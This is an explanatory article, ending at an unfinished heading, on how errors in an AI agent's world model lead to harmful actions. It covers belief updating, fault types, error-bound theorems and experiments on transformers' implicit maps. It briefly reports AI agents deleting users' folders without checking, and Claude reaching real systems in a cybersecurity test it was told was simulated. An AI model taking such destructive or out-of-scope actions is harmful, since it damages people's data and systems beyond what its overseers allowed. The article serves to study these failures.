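# How errors in an AI system's picture of the world lead to harmful actions

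## What a world model is and where errors enter

A world model is an AI system's internal representation of the state of its environment and how actions change it. Systems that act for long stretches without human direction depend on one, whether or not their designers built it as a separate part. If the world model is wrong or incomplete, the system can do damage while pursuing a goal nobody would object to.

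*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small invented example. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to software tools and reading the results, has to delete leftover build files. Its command refers to the work folder through an environment variable, a label that the computer replaces with the folder's address. That variable normally exists on the servers of GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically, but not on the machine in the example. The computer therefore puts nothing in its place, the rest of the address points to a system folder, and the command deletes the machine's own programs. Similar accidents have happened in practice. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI attributed a handful of unexpected deletions mostly to a model that tried to redefine the variable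 for the user's home folder and then deleted the real folder by mistake. *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog account by The CyberSec Guru, attributes the loss of part of an Indian heritage archive to an unset variable.

### State, observation and belief

The state of an environment is whatever about it affects what happens next, such as whether a variable exists. A system seldom has direct access to the state. Instead, it receives observations, which are partial and sometimes noisy readings of the state, such as a camera frame, a database row, or the text that a command prints. An action is anything the system does that can change the state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) presents these terms in a standard formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process. Its two main ingredients are p(s | s′, a), the probability that action a turns state s′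 into state s, and p(o | s), the probability of observation o when the state is s.

The belief state is what the system currently takes to be true of its environment, given everything it has observed and everything people have told it. In the formalism it is a probability for each possible state. After every action the ideal system first predicts the new state and then corrects the prediction with the new observation:

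new belief in s ∝ p(o | s) × Σ p(s | s′, a) × old belief in s′

The sum runs over all the states s′ that the environment may have been in. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the variable exists, but prints its value before deleting anything and gets a blank line. A blank line is certain if the variable is missing and has, say, a 1% chance of appearing if it exists. Printing doesn't change the environment, so the prediction step leaves the belief as it was. The correction step then raises the probability that the variable is missing from 5% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84%.

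We can judge language models against this sum even though they do not compute it explicitly. Errors can enter it in several places. The reading o may be false, the old belief may be out of date, or the model may misjudge what the action does or give too much weight to a faulty sensor. Safety engineers have long used the term "process model" for a controller's beliefs about the process it controls. Stale state is information that was true when recorded but is no longer true when the system acts on it. An operator premise is a statement about the environment that the people running the system give it, such as "this is a simulation".

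Many systems keep a single best guess instead of a full set of probabilities. Zhu notes that acting on the best guess as if it were true is optimal in one classical setting, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. In other settings, the agent's remaining uncertainty can matter. For example, an agent that is 84% sure and one that is 99.99% sure hold the same best guess, but only the second has good grounds for an irreversible step.

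### Explicit and implicit world models

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *World Models* (2026), a survey, uses its core meaning, an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes explicit models, which simulate possible futures step by step, from implicit ones, which store knowledge of the world in learned representations.

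An explicit model often serves as a learned simulator for planning. A planner proposes several sequences of actions, the model predicts where each one leads, and the planner picks the sequence with the best predicted result. It typically carries out only the first action, then takes a new observation and plans again, which limits the effect of a bad prediction. Qwen-AgentWorld, a text-based model from June 2026, predicts what a terminal will print after a command, so that an agent can check the command before running it on a real machine. In an example from Imgrund and colleagues, a simulator of this sort predicts a harmless clean-up, and the agent goes ahead.

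Implicit models have no such separate part. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Zhu points out that when the text alternates between observations and actions, predicting the next action amounts to making a decision, and the same network also forecasts how the environment will respond when it predicts the next observation. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotics, applies the term "implicit world modeling" to systems that map sensory inputs directly to actions. A driving system that turns video directly into steering commands is one example. After an accident, engineers can compare an explicit model's forecast with what happened, but with an implicit model they often have to reconstruct the belief from the system's behaviour or from any reasoning it wrote down.

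A mathematical result justifies speaking of a world model even when no component of a system is called one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to recover that model from the agent's choices. An experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can start with one action and then see a certain outcome at most k times in n tries, or start with a different action and see the outcome more than k times. A near-optimal agent starts with the action that belongs to the likelier alternative, so the experimenter can estimate the outcome's probability by raising k until the agent's first action changes. If the agent is optimal, the true probability is 0.5 and the goals have 101 successive parts, the estimate is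 guaranteed to be within about 0.07 of the true value. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

The guarantee covers only agents that come close to the best possible success on every goal in a large set, and it allows for error, so an agent it covers can still be wrong about one particular folder. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models with enough training on how environments respond can keep track of a text-based world over long exchanges, but that their reliability depends on how much behaviour the training covered and how complex the environment is. Zhu adds that ordinary language training does not guarantee good predictions about unfamiliar interventions.

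### The six-stage loop

A belief is one part of a longer process. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises 163 works on the safety of world models around a loop of six stages. The stages are functions, and a single network may perform several. For example, a warehouse robot might be driving towards a pallet half hidden behind a shelf.

The loop begins with data and observations, including training data and live sensor readings. If a camera frame arrives half a second late while the robot moves towards the pallet at two metres per second, the pallet appears a metre further away than it is.

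State and memory turn readings into a belief about the present. Here the frames arrive on time, but once the shelf blocks the view, the robot's internal map drops the pallet and shows clear floor. A map can also keep a pallet that a worker has since moved.

Errors can also enter through dynamics, the prediction of what each action will do. Even with a correct map, the model may underestimate the stopping distance under a heavy load. Small mistakes can grow over a long forecast because each predicted step is the input to the next. This is called compounding error.

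At the evaluation and planning stage, the system scores the predicted futures and selects one. Suppose the model correctly gives a shortcut a 2% chance of a collision. A planner that ranks routes only by average delivery time may still take it. A safety rule does not always help. Wang and colleagues explain that a limit on average cost can still permit a few severe violations. Planning can also magnify earlier mistakes, because a planner that searches through many options tends to select those whose results its world model wrongly predicts to be good. This is called model exploitation.

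Action and control carry out the plan. Even a correct command to brake may reach the wheels too late. Designers can add an interlock at this stage, a separate mechanism that blocks an action unless a source independent of the system's beliefs confirms that a condition is met. A light beam across the aisle could provide this confirmation for the robot.

The last stage, feedback and update, records the outcome for later decisions and training. Suppose the planner orders full speed, a safety override brakes instead, and the log pairs "full speed" with "no collision". A model that learns from this log will wrongly predict that full speed does not lead to a collision in that situation.

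Wang and colleagues present such chains as ways harm could occur, not as reconstructions of accidents. They note that few studies follow an error from a prediction to its consequence.

### Three questions about a harmful action

Three questions help to distinguish a false belief from a bad choice in a particular accident. Slight variations of the clean-up example illustrate a "no" answer to each question.

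| Question | If the answer is no | In the clean-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Were the system's inputs and instructions true? | Upstream fault: an error in what people or sensors gave the system, present before the model processed anything | The operator states that the machine is a GitHub Actions server, and it is not |
| Did the system infer correctly from them? | Model fault: an error the system itself makes in inferring the present state or predicting the result of an action from adequate information | The agent has evidence that it is on an ordinary machine and still treats the variable as certain to exist |
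| Given its belief, was the action acceptable? | Choice fault: an action that was unacceptable even given what the system believed | The agent rates the variable as probably present and deletes without looking |

The agent in the original example lacked information but was not told anything false. The right response to missing information is doubt. Wang and colleagues make the same point about forecasts, which can be uncertain without failing but do fail when their confidence doesn't match their error rate. An agent that treats missing information as grounds for certainty has therefore made a model fault. If it registers the doubt but deletes the files anyway, when it could have printed the variable first, the fault is one of choice.

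One event can involve all three. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described in 2026, the company's prompt to its language model Claude incorrectly described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Claude reached real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. This leaves open whether Claude should have noticed the error and whether its conduct was acceptable given what it believed.

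The questions correspond roughly to the stages of the loop. False live readings are upstream faults, errors of memory and dynamics are model faults, and many planning errors are choice faults. A false log entry becomes an upstream fault the next time the system relies on it. Brakes that engage late fit none of the three categories, because the inputs, the belief and the command may all have been sound.

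Errors caused by gaps in training data are harder to classify. If nobody ever recorded the robot braking under a heavy load, Wang and colleagues attribute the bad forecast to data, because their rule assigns a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. Under the three questions, it is a model fault, because the robot had true readings of its load and speed when it acted but predicted the wrong result. The earliest-stage rule helps an engineer decide where to start repairs, but it is less suited to judging conduct, since a system can receive a false reading and then also act recklessly on it.

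The record is often not enough to determine which part of the system failed first. Wang and colleagues point out that a collision alone cannot establish this. Fully attributing the failure requires the observations, the system's estimate of the state, the alternatives it predicted, and the actions it selected and actually carried out.

### Wrong goals and deliberate manipulation

All of these faults can occur in a system with a good goal. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides AI risks partly by what the system knows. A mistake is harm that the AI did not know it would cause. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes an outage. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent,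 and in misuse, a person instructs it to cause harm. Real cases often mix these categories, according to the paper.

One way to tell a wrong belief from a wrong goal is to imagine correcting the belief. If the grid agent would reduce the load once it knew the line was worn, the belief was the problem, but if it would overload the line anyway, the problem was the goal. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction within planning. Better predictions would help a planner that underestimates a hazard its objective includes, but not one whose objective omits the hazard.

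This test works less well for choice faults. An agent that deletes files on a guess would probably have stopped had it known the truth, but its willingness to risk someone else's files also reflects how its training weighed caution against finishing the task. The meaning of "knowing" is unclear too. Shah and colleagues class a system as misaligned even if training has taught it to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. That is an error about values, whereas the error in the power-line case is about the physical condition of a line.

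Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside in their own work. They expect mistakes to cause severe harm (significant harm to humanity) much less often than misuse or misalignment, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering can reduce mistakes drastically. Their judgement does not cover how often smaller losses occur, such as a deleted archive or a collision in a warehouse.

An attacker can plant the same false belief that a broken sensor would produce. Such manipulation is a separate subject, mainly because an attacker, unlike a broken sensor, can study a defence and adapt to it. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues reject results on random faults as evidence of protection against an adaptive attacker.

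## Theory: how a false belief becomes a harmful choice

An agent with an acceptable goal can do serious harm because a single number in its world model is wrong. Suppose an agent can delete a folder to free up space. If the folder is disposable, deleting it gains 1 unit of value. If the folder holds the only copy of someone's work, deleting it loses 1,000. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0. If p is the probability that the folder is not disposable, the expected value of deleting it is

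(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p

Deletion therefore has a positive expected value only if p is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The true probability is 1%, but the agent believes it is 0.01%. The agent can also run a check that always reveals whether the folder is disposable but reduces the payoff by 0.2. After a check, it deletes the folder only if the folder is disposable, so checking first has an expected value of (1 − p) − 0.2.

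| Option | Value the agent expects (p = 0.01%) | True expected value (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.90 | −9.01 |
| Check first | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0 | 0 |

The agent deletes the folder without checking. Its false belief leads it to make the wrong decision about both deleting and checking. Checking would reduce the agent's gain by 0.2 and prevent an expected loss of 1,000p. The agent believes this expected loss is only 0.1, so it doesn't check, but the expected loss is actually 10. Over 10,000 such decisions, the agent would expect one disaster and a total gain of about 9,000, but it would cause about 100 disasters and a total loss of about 90,000.

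Not every error has this effect. Checking is better than deleting immediately whenever p is above 0.02%, so an agent that believed p was 0.03% would check, even though that estimate is too low by a factor of more than 30. Doubt about the estimate can also lead the agent to check. If it thought 0.01% was probably right but allowed a one-in-fifty chance that the true figure was 1%, its average estimate would rise to about 0.03%, which is above the threshold.

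Judged by expected value alone, the agent that puts the risk at 0.01% has not made a choice fault, because it took the best option given its belief. The fault is in the belief, and is an upstream fault or a model fault depending on where the figure came from. An agent that put the risk at 0.05% and still deleted immediately would have made a choice fault, because by its own figures checking first was worth 0.80 and deleting immediately only 0.50. Under a stricter standard that requires a check before every irreversible step, both deletions would be choice faults.

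### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, the simulation lemma gives an upper limit on how much a model's errors at each step can distort the predicted value of a whole plan. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration.

The lemma concerns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A policy's value is its expected total reward, where each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. It is also the highest value any policy can have.

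The model may be wrong about the reward by at most ε_R in any state. It may also be wrong about what happens next. To measure this, we take the difference between the true and the predicted probability of each possible next state and add up the sizes of these differences. The total is at most ε_T. A model that moves 1% of the probability from the right state to a wrong one has an ε_T of 0.02, because the 1% is missing in one place and surplus in another. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original result as

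|true value − predicted value| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Errors about rewards add up over the horizon. Errors about the next state are worse, because a longer horizon brings both more chances for an error and more reward to lose each time. This is why the second term contains the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also treats reward errors as less severe.

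Lobel and Parr found that the original formula greatly overstates the error for long plans. In effect, it lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than 100%. They instead tracked the overlap between the model and reality, meaning the share of probability on which the two still agree. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2) to the power t, which never falls below zero. This gives a smaller limit:

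|true value − predicted value| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The table applies both formulas to a model that has every reward right but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon and highest possible value | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

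With the same model, the estimated value of a plan can therefore be off by about 8% of the highest possible value over ten steps, by half over a hundred, and by 91% over a thousand.

Lobel and Parr also proved that their limit is the lowest possible under the same conditions, by constructing a case that reaches it exactly. In a version of this case, a process earns 1 at every step but has a 1% chance each time of entering a state where it earns nothing from then on. The model leaves that state out, so with γ at 0.99 it predicts a value of 100, when the true value is about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes this result to mean that improvement has to come from how a model learns, since a sharper analysis of the same errors will not lower the limit.

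These limits apply to a fixed policy. An agent that uses the model to choose its policy can fall short of the best available policy by up to twice these limits, because the model may both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one.

The folder decision is a one-step case of the same relationship. The agent's probability estimate was off by 0.99 percentage points, and the two outcomes differed in value by 1,001 units. The product of these numbers, 9.91, is the gap between the value the agent expected (0.90) and the true value (−9.01). A small error in probability becomes a large error in value when the stakes are high or the plan is long.

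### Compounding error

The overlap formula also describes compounding error over a long forecast. If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, the chance that a forecast contains no error is 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and 0.7% after 500. To have a 99% chance of completing 100 steps without error, the model would need an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

The 37% figure depends on the errors being independent. With the same average error rate per step, 99% of forecasts would be free of error if all the errors fell in the other 1%, but no forecast would be free of error if each 100-step forecast contained exactly one. The average error rate alone therefore does not determine how often a long plan goes wrong. Some errors also make no difference to the outcome, and later steps may cancel out others.

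A common precaution is to keep forecasts short. Some methods run a learned model for fewer than about ten steps at a time because the error grows with the square of the number of steps, according to the 2022 survey. Planning again from a new observation after each action helps only if the error shows up in what the agent observes while it can still undo the action. How quickly the forecasts of real systems drift has to be measured by experiment.

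### Model exploitation

The simulation lemma assumes a limit on the model's error in every state, but developers usually know only the average error on the data they collected. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma for this situation, with an extra term for how far the policy under evaluation differs from the policy that collected the data. Planning tends to increase this difference because a planner searches for a better policy than the one that collected the data. It is then likely to encounter the model's errors and select plans that those errors make look good.

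A small example shows how strong the effect can be. A planner has one safe plan, which the model correctly values at 1, and a number of risky plans, each with a true value of −1. The model values each risky plan correctly 80% of the time, 3 too high 10% of the time, and 3 too low 10% of the time. The errors are independent and average to zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, so it picks a risky plan whenever the model values at least one of them at 2.

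With a single risky plan available, the planner picks an overvalued risky plan 10% of the time. With ten it does so 65% of the time, and with fifty, 99.5%. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, and only the number of risky plans changes. The model overvalues just one risky plan in ten, but it has overvalued every risky plan that the planner picks. Testing the model on randomly drawn plans would therefore overstate its reliability on the plans the agent carries out. One remedy is pessimistic planning, which marks down plans whose predicted results are uncertain.

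Choosing what to check can select for errors in a similar way. An agent that checks only the folders it is unsure about will never check the ones it is confidently wrong about.

### The good regulator theorem

If competent behaviour required an accurate world model, a false belief would be an unlikely explanation for harm done by a capable agent, and investigators would have more reason to suspect its choices. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a competent regulator does require a model. By "regulator" they meant anything that acts to control the outcome of a process, such as an airport's control tower or a brain.

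In Conant and Ashby's setting, the state of the system and the action of the regulator together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how widely its probability is spread, is as low as possible. Their theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to a given state of the system with the same action. They called such a regulator a model of the system, because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping".

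The proof has two steps. First, suppose that in some state a regulator chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so this regulator cannot be the best one. Any actions that the best regulator mixes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Second, because these actions have the same outcome, the simplest of the best regulators uses only one of them.

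Conant and Ashby concluded that building a model was no longer optional for anyone designing a regulator. They acknowledged that some regulators work equally well without being models, but considered those regulators needlessly complex.

Critics argue that the theorem's conclusion is much stronger than its proof supports. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) notes that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so the regulator has nothing to infer. A device that merely copies its input would count as a model, and *General agents contain world models* notes that a device that does the same thing in every state would too. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also calls the definitions loose, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

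Using low entropy as the measure of success is also a problem. In a discussion of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), a commenter objected that low entropy makes an outcome predictable but does not determine which outcome occurs. By this standard, an agent that destroyed the archive every time would be a perfect regulator. The post extends the theorem to regulators that see only part of the system. Such a regulator behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state from what it sees and then acted on those probabilities alone. According to the post, this describes the regulator's behaviour but does not reveal its internal structure.

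Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, offer a replacement that covers every successful regulator. They represent a belief as the set of states that the environment might be in. They prove that an observer can always attribute such beliefs to an agent that keeps its situation within acceptable limits, and that these beliefs will change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information. Because the result is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, can be assigned a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues expect many systems of interest to fall somewhere between a doorstop and a detective whose beliefs follow the evidence as suspects are eliminated.

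Wentworth worked out conditions under which an agent has to store a model of a system. The agent must receive information before it knows which decision it will face, it must have a reason to store as little information as possible, and the possible decisions must be varied enough that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states could matter to at least one of them. Under these conditions, an agent that always makes the best decision while storing as little as possible has to keep exactly those probabilities, because the decisions it may face are so varied.

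### What the general-agents theorem guarantees

The theorem in *General agents contain world models*, by which an experimenter can reconstruct a world model from a capable agent's choices, applies the same idea to goals. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities do not change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and does not act at random. For every goal with up to n successive parts, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, the reconstructed estimate is off by at most

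√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof relies on the agent's choice between two goals, seeing a result at most k times in n tries or seeing it more than k times. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), another version of the same paper, explains why the agent's preference reveals P. The number of times the result occurs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If P is 0.3 and there are 100 tries, the result will probably occur more than 29 times, but probably not more than 30 times. An optimal agent therefore changes its preference when k reaches 30. An imperfect agent may change a little earlier or later, because near that point the two goals are almost equally likely to succeed and picking the worse one barely lowers its chance of success, so the agent's failure rate makes the estimate of P less precise.

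The guarantee is weak for rare events. For an optimal agent with goals of 101 parts and an event whose true probability is 1%, as in the folder decision, the formula allows an error of 1.4 percentage points, so an estimate of 0.01% or even zero is within the limit. The formula would rule out the folder agent's belief only if the goals had more than about 200 parts. Many serious accidents are improbable transitions, and Richens and colleagues accept that an agent may never have to learn some such transitions if it is imperfect or its goals are limited in length.

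The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other also limits the theorem's use for safety, because it rules out permanent damage. An environment in which a deleted archive stays deleted violates it, so the theorem does not cover irreversible actions, for which accurate beliefs matter most. Cifuentes kept this assumption when extending the theorem.

The guarantee does not cover agents with short horizons. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the state immediately after its next action, we can infer nothing about the probabilities from even perfect performance. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is. It would choose the same action whether its two options had success rates of 95% and 90% or of 2% and 1%. Knowing only the order of the options would not be enough in the folder decision, which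 depends on whether the risk is above or below 0.02%.

In practice, an agent can fail to meet the assumptions and still have a model that is accurate on average. In the paper's experiments, which used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely on some goals at every goal length tested. The experimenters could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A low average error is less reassuring for safety, because one transition that the agent's model gets badly wrong may be enough to cause an accident.

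In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that it is unrealistic to assume an agent is competent across all goals. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and its choices depend only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is some sufficiently long goal on which the agent exceeds that rate. They expect a capable agent's world model to be accurate in some parts and not others, and note that agents often succeed with a completely wrong picture of whatever their tasks do not depend on. Success at an online purchase, for example, may depend on a few critical steps such as logging in and submitting the order.

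Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. For an optimal agent with 101 tries, they limit the error to about half a percentage point, which is small enough to rule out the folder agent's false belief. However, their procedure compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so it can confirm that an agent understands a hazard only if somebody has already measured that hazard.

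An investigator cannot infer from these theorems that a generally capable agent knew about a particular danger. A highly capable agent can still be wrong about a rare event, an irreversible one, or anything its tasks have never depended on.

### Models that suit the task but not safety

A model can also omit a hazard without being wrong by the standard used to train it. Wang and colleagues distinguish a model that is sufficient for its task from one that is sufficient for safety. Two situations may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable the agent needs to choose a safe action.

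Some systems are designed to keep only the information the task requires. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learns to predict rewards, good moves and the value of a position, and is not trained to reproduce what it observes. This saves computation on irrelevant detail, but what counts as irrelevant depends on the rewards and tasks used in training.

Suppose a clean-up agent earns reward according to how much disk space it frees. Two folders are the same size, but only one has a backup. Deleting either frees the same space, now and in every possible continuation, so the agent's model can treat the folders as identical without losing any accuracy about reward. Both error terms in the simulation lemma are then zero, and the lemma guarantees that the predicted value is exactly right. But that value measures only freed disk space, so it does not include the harm of deleting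 the only copy of someone's work.

Correcting the objective afterwards would not alone repair this system. The developers could add a penalty for unrecoverable losses, but the planner could not apply it because the model no longer records which folder has a backup. Under the three questions for judging a harmful action, this is a model fault if the agent received the backup status and its model discarded it, even though the cause lies in how the developers defined success. The omission may also persist in a policy trained on the model's imagined experience. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy may keep the model's biases after it stops using the model.

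A model may also work in one environment and fail when that environment changes. In a plant where a warning light comes on at the moment a tank overheats, an agent can predict both events perfectly, and reach every goal that involves them, without knowing which one causes the other. But if a technician disconnects the light, an agent that believes the light causes the heat will wrongly expect the tank not to overheat. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Good performance on many different tasks is therefore weak evidence about what an agent will believe after a repair, a software update or a move to another site.

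### Inferring beliefs and estimating frequencies

An observer may not be able to tell a false belief from a bad choice, even with a complete record of what an agent did. The folder agent believed that the risk was 0.01% and counted the loss as 1,000, so it put the expected loss at 0.1. An agent that correctly believed the risk was 1%, but counted the loss as only 10, would also put the expected loss at 0.1. It would value immediate deletion at 0.89 and checking first at 0.79, so it would also delete without checking. An observer who saw only this decision could not tell whether the agent was mistaken about the folder or knew the risk and cared too little about the damage.

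If the two agents instead had to bet a fixed sum on whether the folder was disposable, the odds they accepted would reveal their beliefs, because the value of the folder's contents would no longer affect the choice. The method of Richens and colleagues works on the same principle, since the experimenter sets the goals. They show that it can recover the agent's own beliefs, rather than the true probabilities, if the agent acts nearly as well as possible given its own model. That condition excludes agents whose choices don't follow from their beliefs, so the method can't diagnose a choice fault on its own.

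Theory is even less informative about how often any of this happens. The simulation lemma sets an upper limit on the damage from a given error, but a model with that error may cause no damage if it confuses only outcomes of equal value. The theorems about general agents depend on failure rates and goal lengths that would have to be measured for each deployed system. The examples of compounding error and model exploitation use error rates chosen for easy arithmetic.

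Estimating real harm would require knowing how many consequential decisions agents make, in what share of them a belief is wrong enough to change the decision, and in what share of those no check or interlock stops the action. The mathematics doesn't determine any of these. If an agent makes a million unchecked deletions a year, it destroys 10,000 valuable folders when the true risk is 1% and ten when it is 0.001%. Only records of agents' actual deletions can show which risk is closer to the truth.

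## Experiments on whether AI systems predict their environment correctly

Researchers can test a world model directly by comparing its predictions with what happens, in settings where a wrong prediction harms nobody. The results depend heavily on which predictions they test. Several models have predicted the next step almost perfectly while getting other facts about the same environment wrong.

### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

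Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, one for each move. The networks never received a map, and their only task was to predict the next direction.

One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections, another from slight variations on those routes, and a third from random routes. On ordinary tests, nearly every turn that all three networks predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible.

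Making legal moves in a game is weak evidence that an AI system has an accurate picture of its environment, as Vafa and colleagues showed with a modified version of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

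A stricter test uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Both routes have the same legal continuations, so a network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after each. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-wandering network scored 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks. Some streets ran in impossible directions, and others passed over neighbouring streets. Occasional errors did not seem to explain this, because when they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

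They then simulated detours by replacing some of the network's chosen turns with other legal turns, so that it had to find a new route. All streets stayed open. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid when the replacements were random.

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wanderings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
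| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route network's training data included few taxis that were off course. Its excellent results on normal rides did not indicate how quickly it would fail when a taxi left its route.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later examined the inside of the random-wandering network in *World Modeling in Transformers* and disputed the claim that its map was incoherent. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could detect this from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time. They could also usually recover which intersection each legal move would lead to.

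To test whether the network used this information, they changed the taxi's position in its internal record to a different intersection, close to the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network's next move was right for the new position. Without the edit, it never made that move.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to the network losing track of its position, although its map is good. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When a ride is already long and the destination is still far away, which rarely happened in training, the signal for the current position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can replace it. The network may then choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of ordinary test rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and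 success on detours from 63% to 72%.

Both explanations describe a model fault, but they call for different repairs. In the first, the network represented the streets incorrectly, while in the second it represented the streets correctly but had the wrong location for the taxi. Its routes alone could not show which explanation was right. The original criticism still applies to the two networks that learned from shortest or nearly shortest routes, because Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in them.

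*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn produced routes that implied more accurate maps. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of equal size and could recover 95% of street connections from the one trained this way, compared with 82% from the other. Success on detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

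### Orbits without the law of gravity

An AI system that predicts accurately on one task may not do so on a related one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million planetary systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would move next. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

According to Newton, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on some examples of true forces and had it predict the rest. A network that already relied on something like Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this one predicted poorly. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of planetary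 systems, and found five different formulas, all wrong. One depended only on one body's mass, not on distance. When they did the same for a comparison model that was given the masses, velocities and positions directly, they found the correct law every time.

The same researchers found a clue to what such networks learn instead by training them on records of Othello, a board game, and then having them reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often contained errors, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had kept enough information to predict legal moves, which their training rewarded, but had lost other facts about the board. The imagined clean-up agent's model had a similar gap because it ignored backups.

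In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code. The network therefore had to learn which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could not work out the force of gravity.

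Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that the network learned to tolerate small errors. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it received. Its internal activity almost perfectly encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit when it received 100 positions, and the gravitational force when it received only two.

The network with the longer record made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one with the poorer representation of gravity. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model must learn the underlying mechanism to handle situations very unlike its training data. An ellipse, for example, predicts a planet's path well only if no other large body disturbs the planet.

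### Videos of what a robot will do

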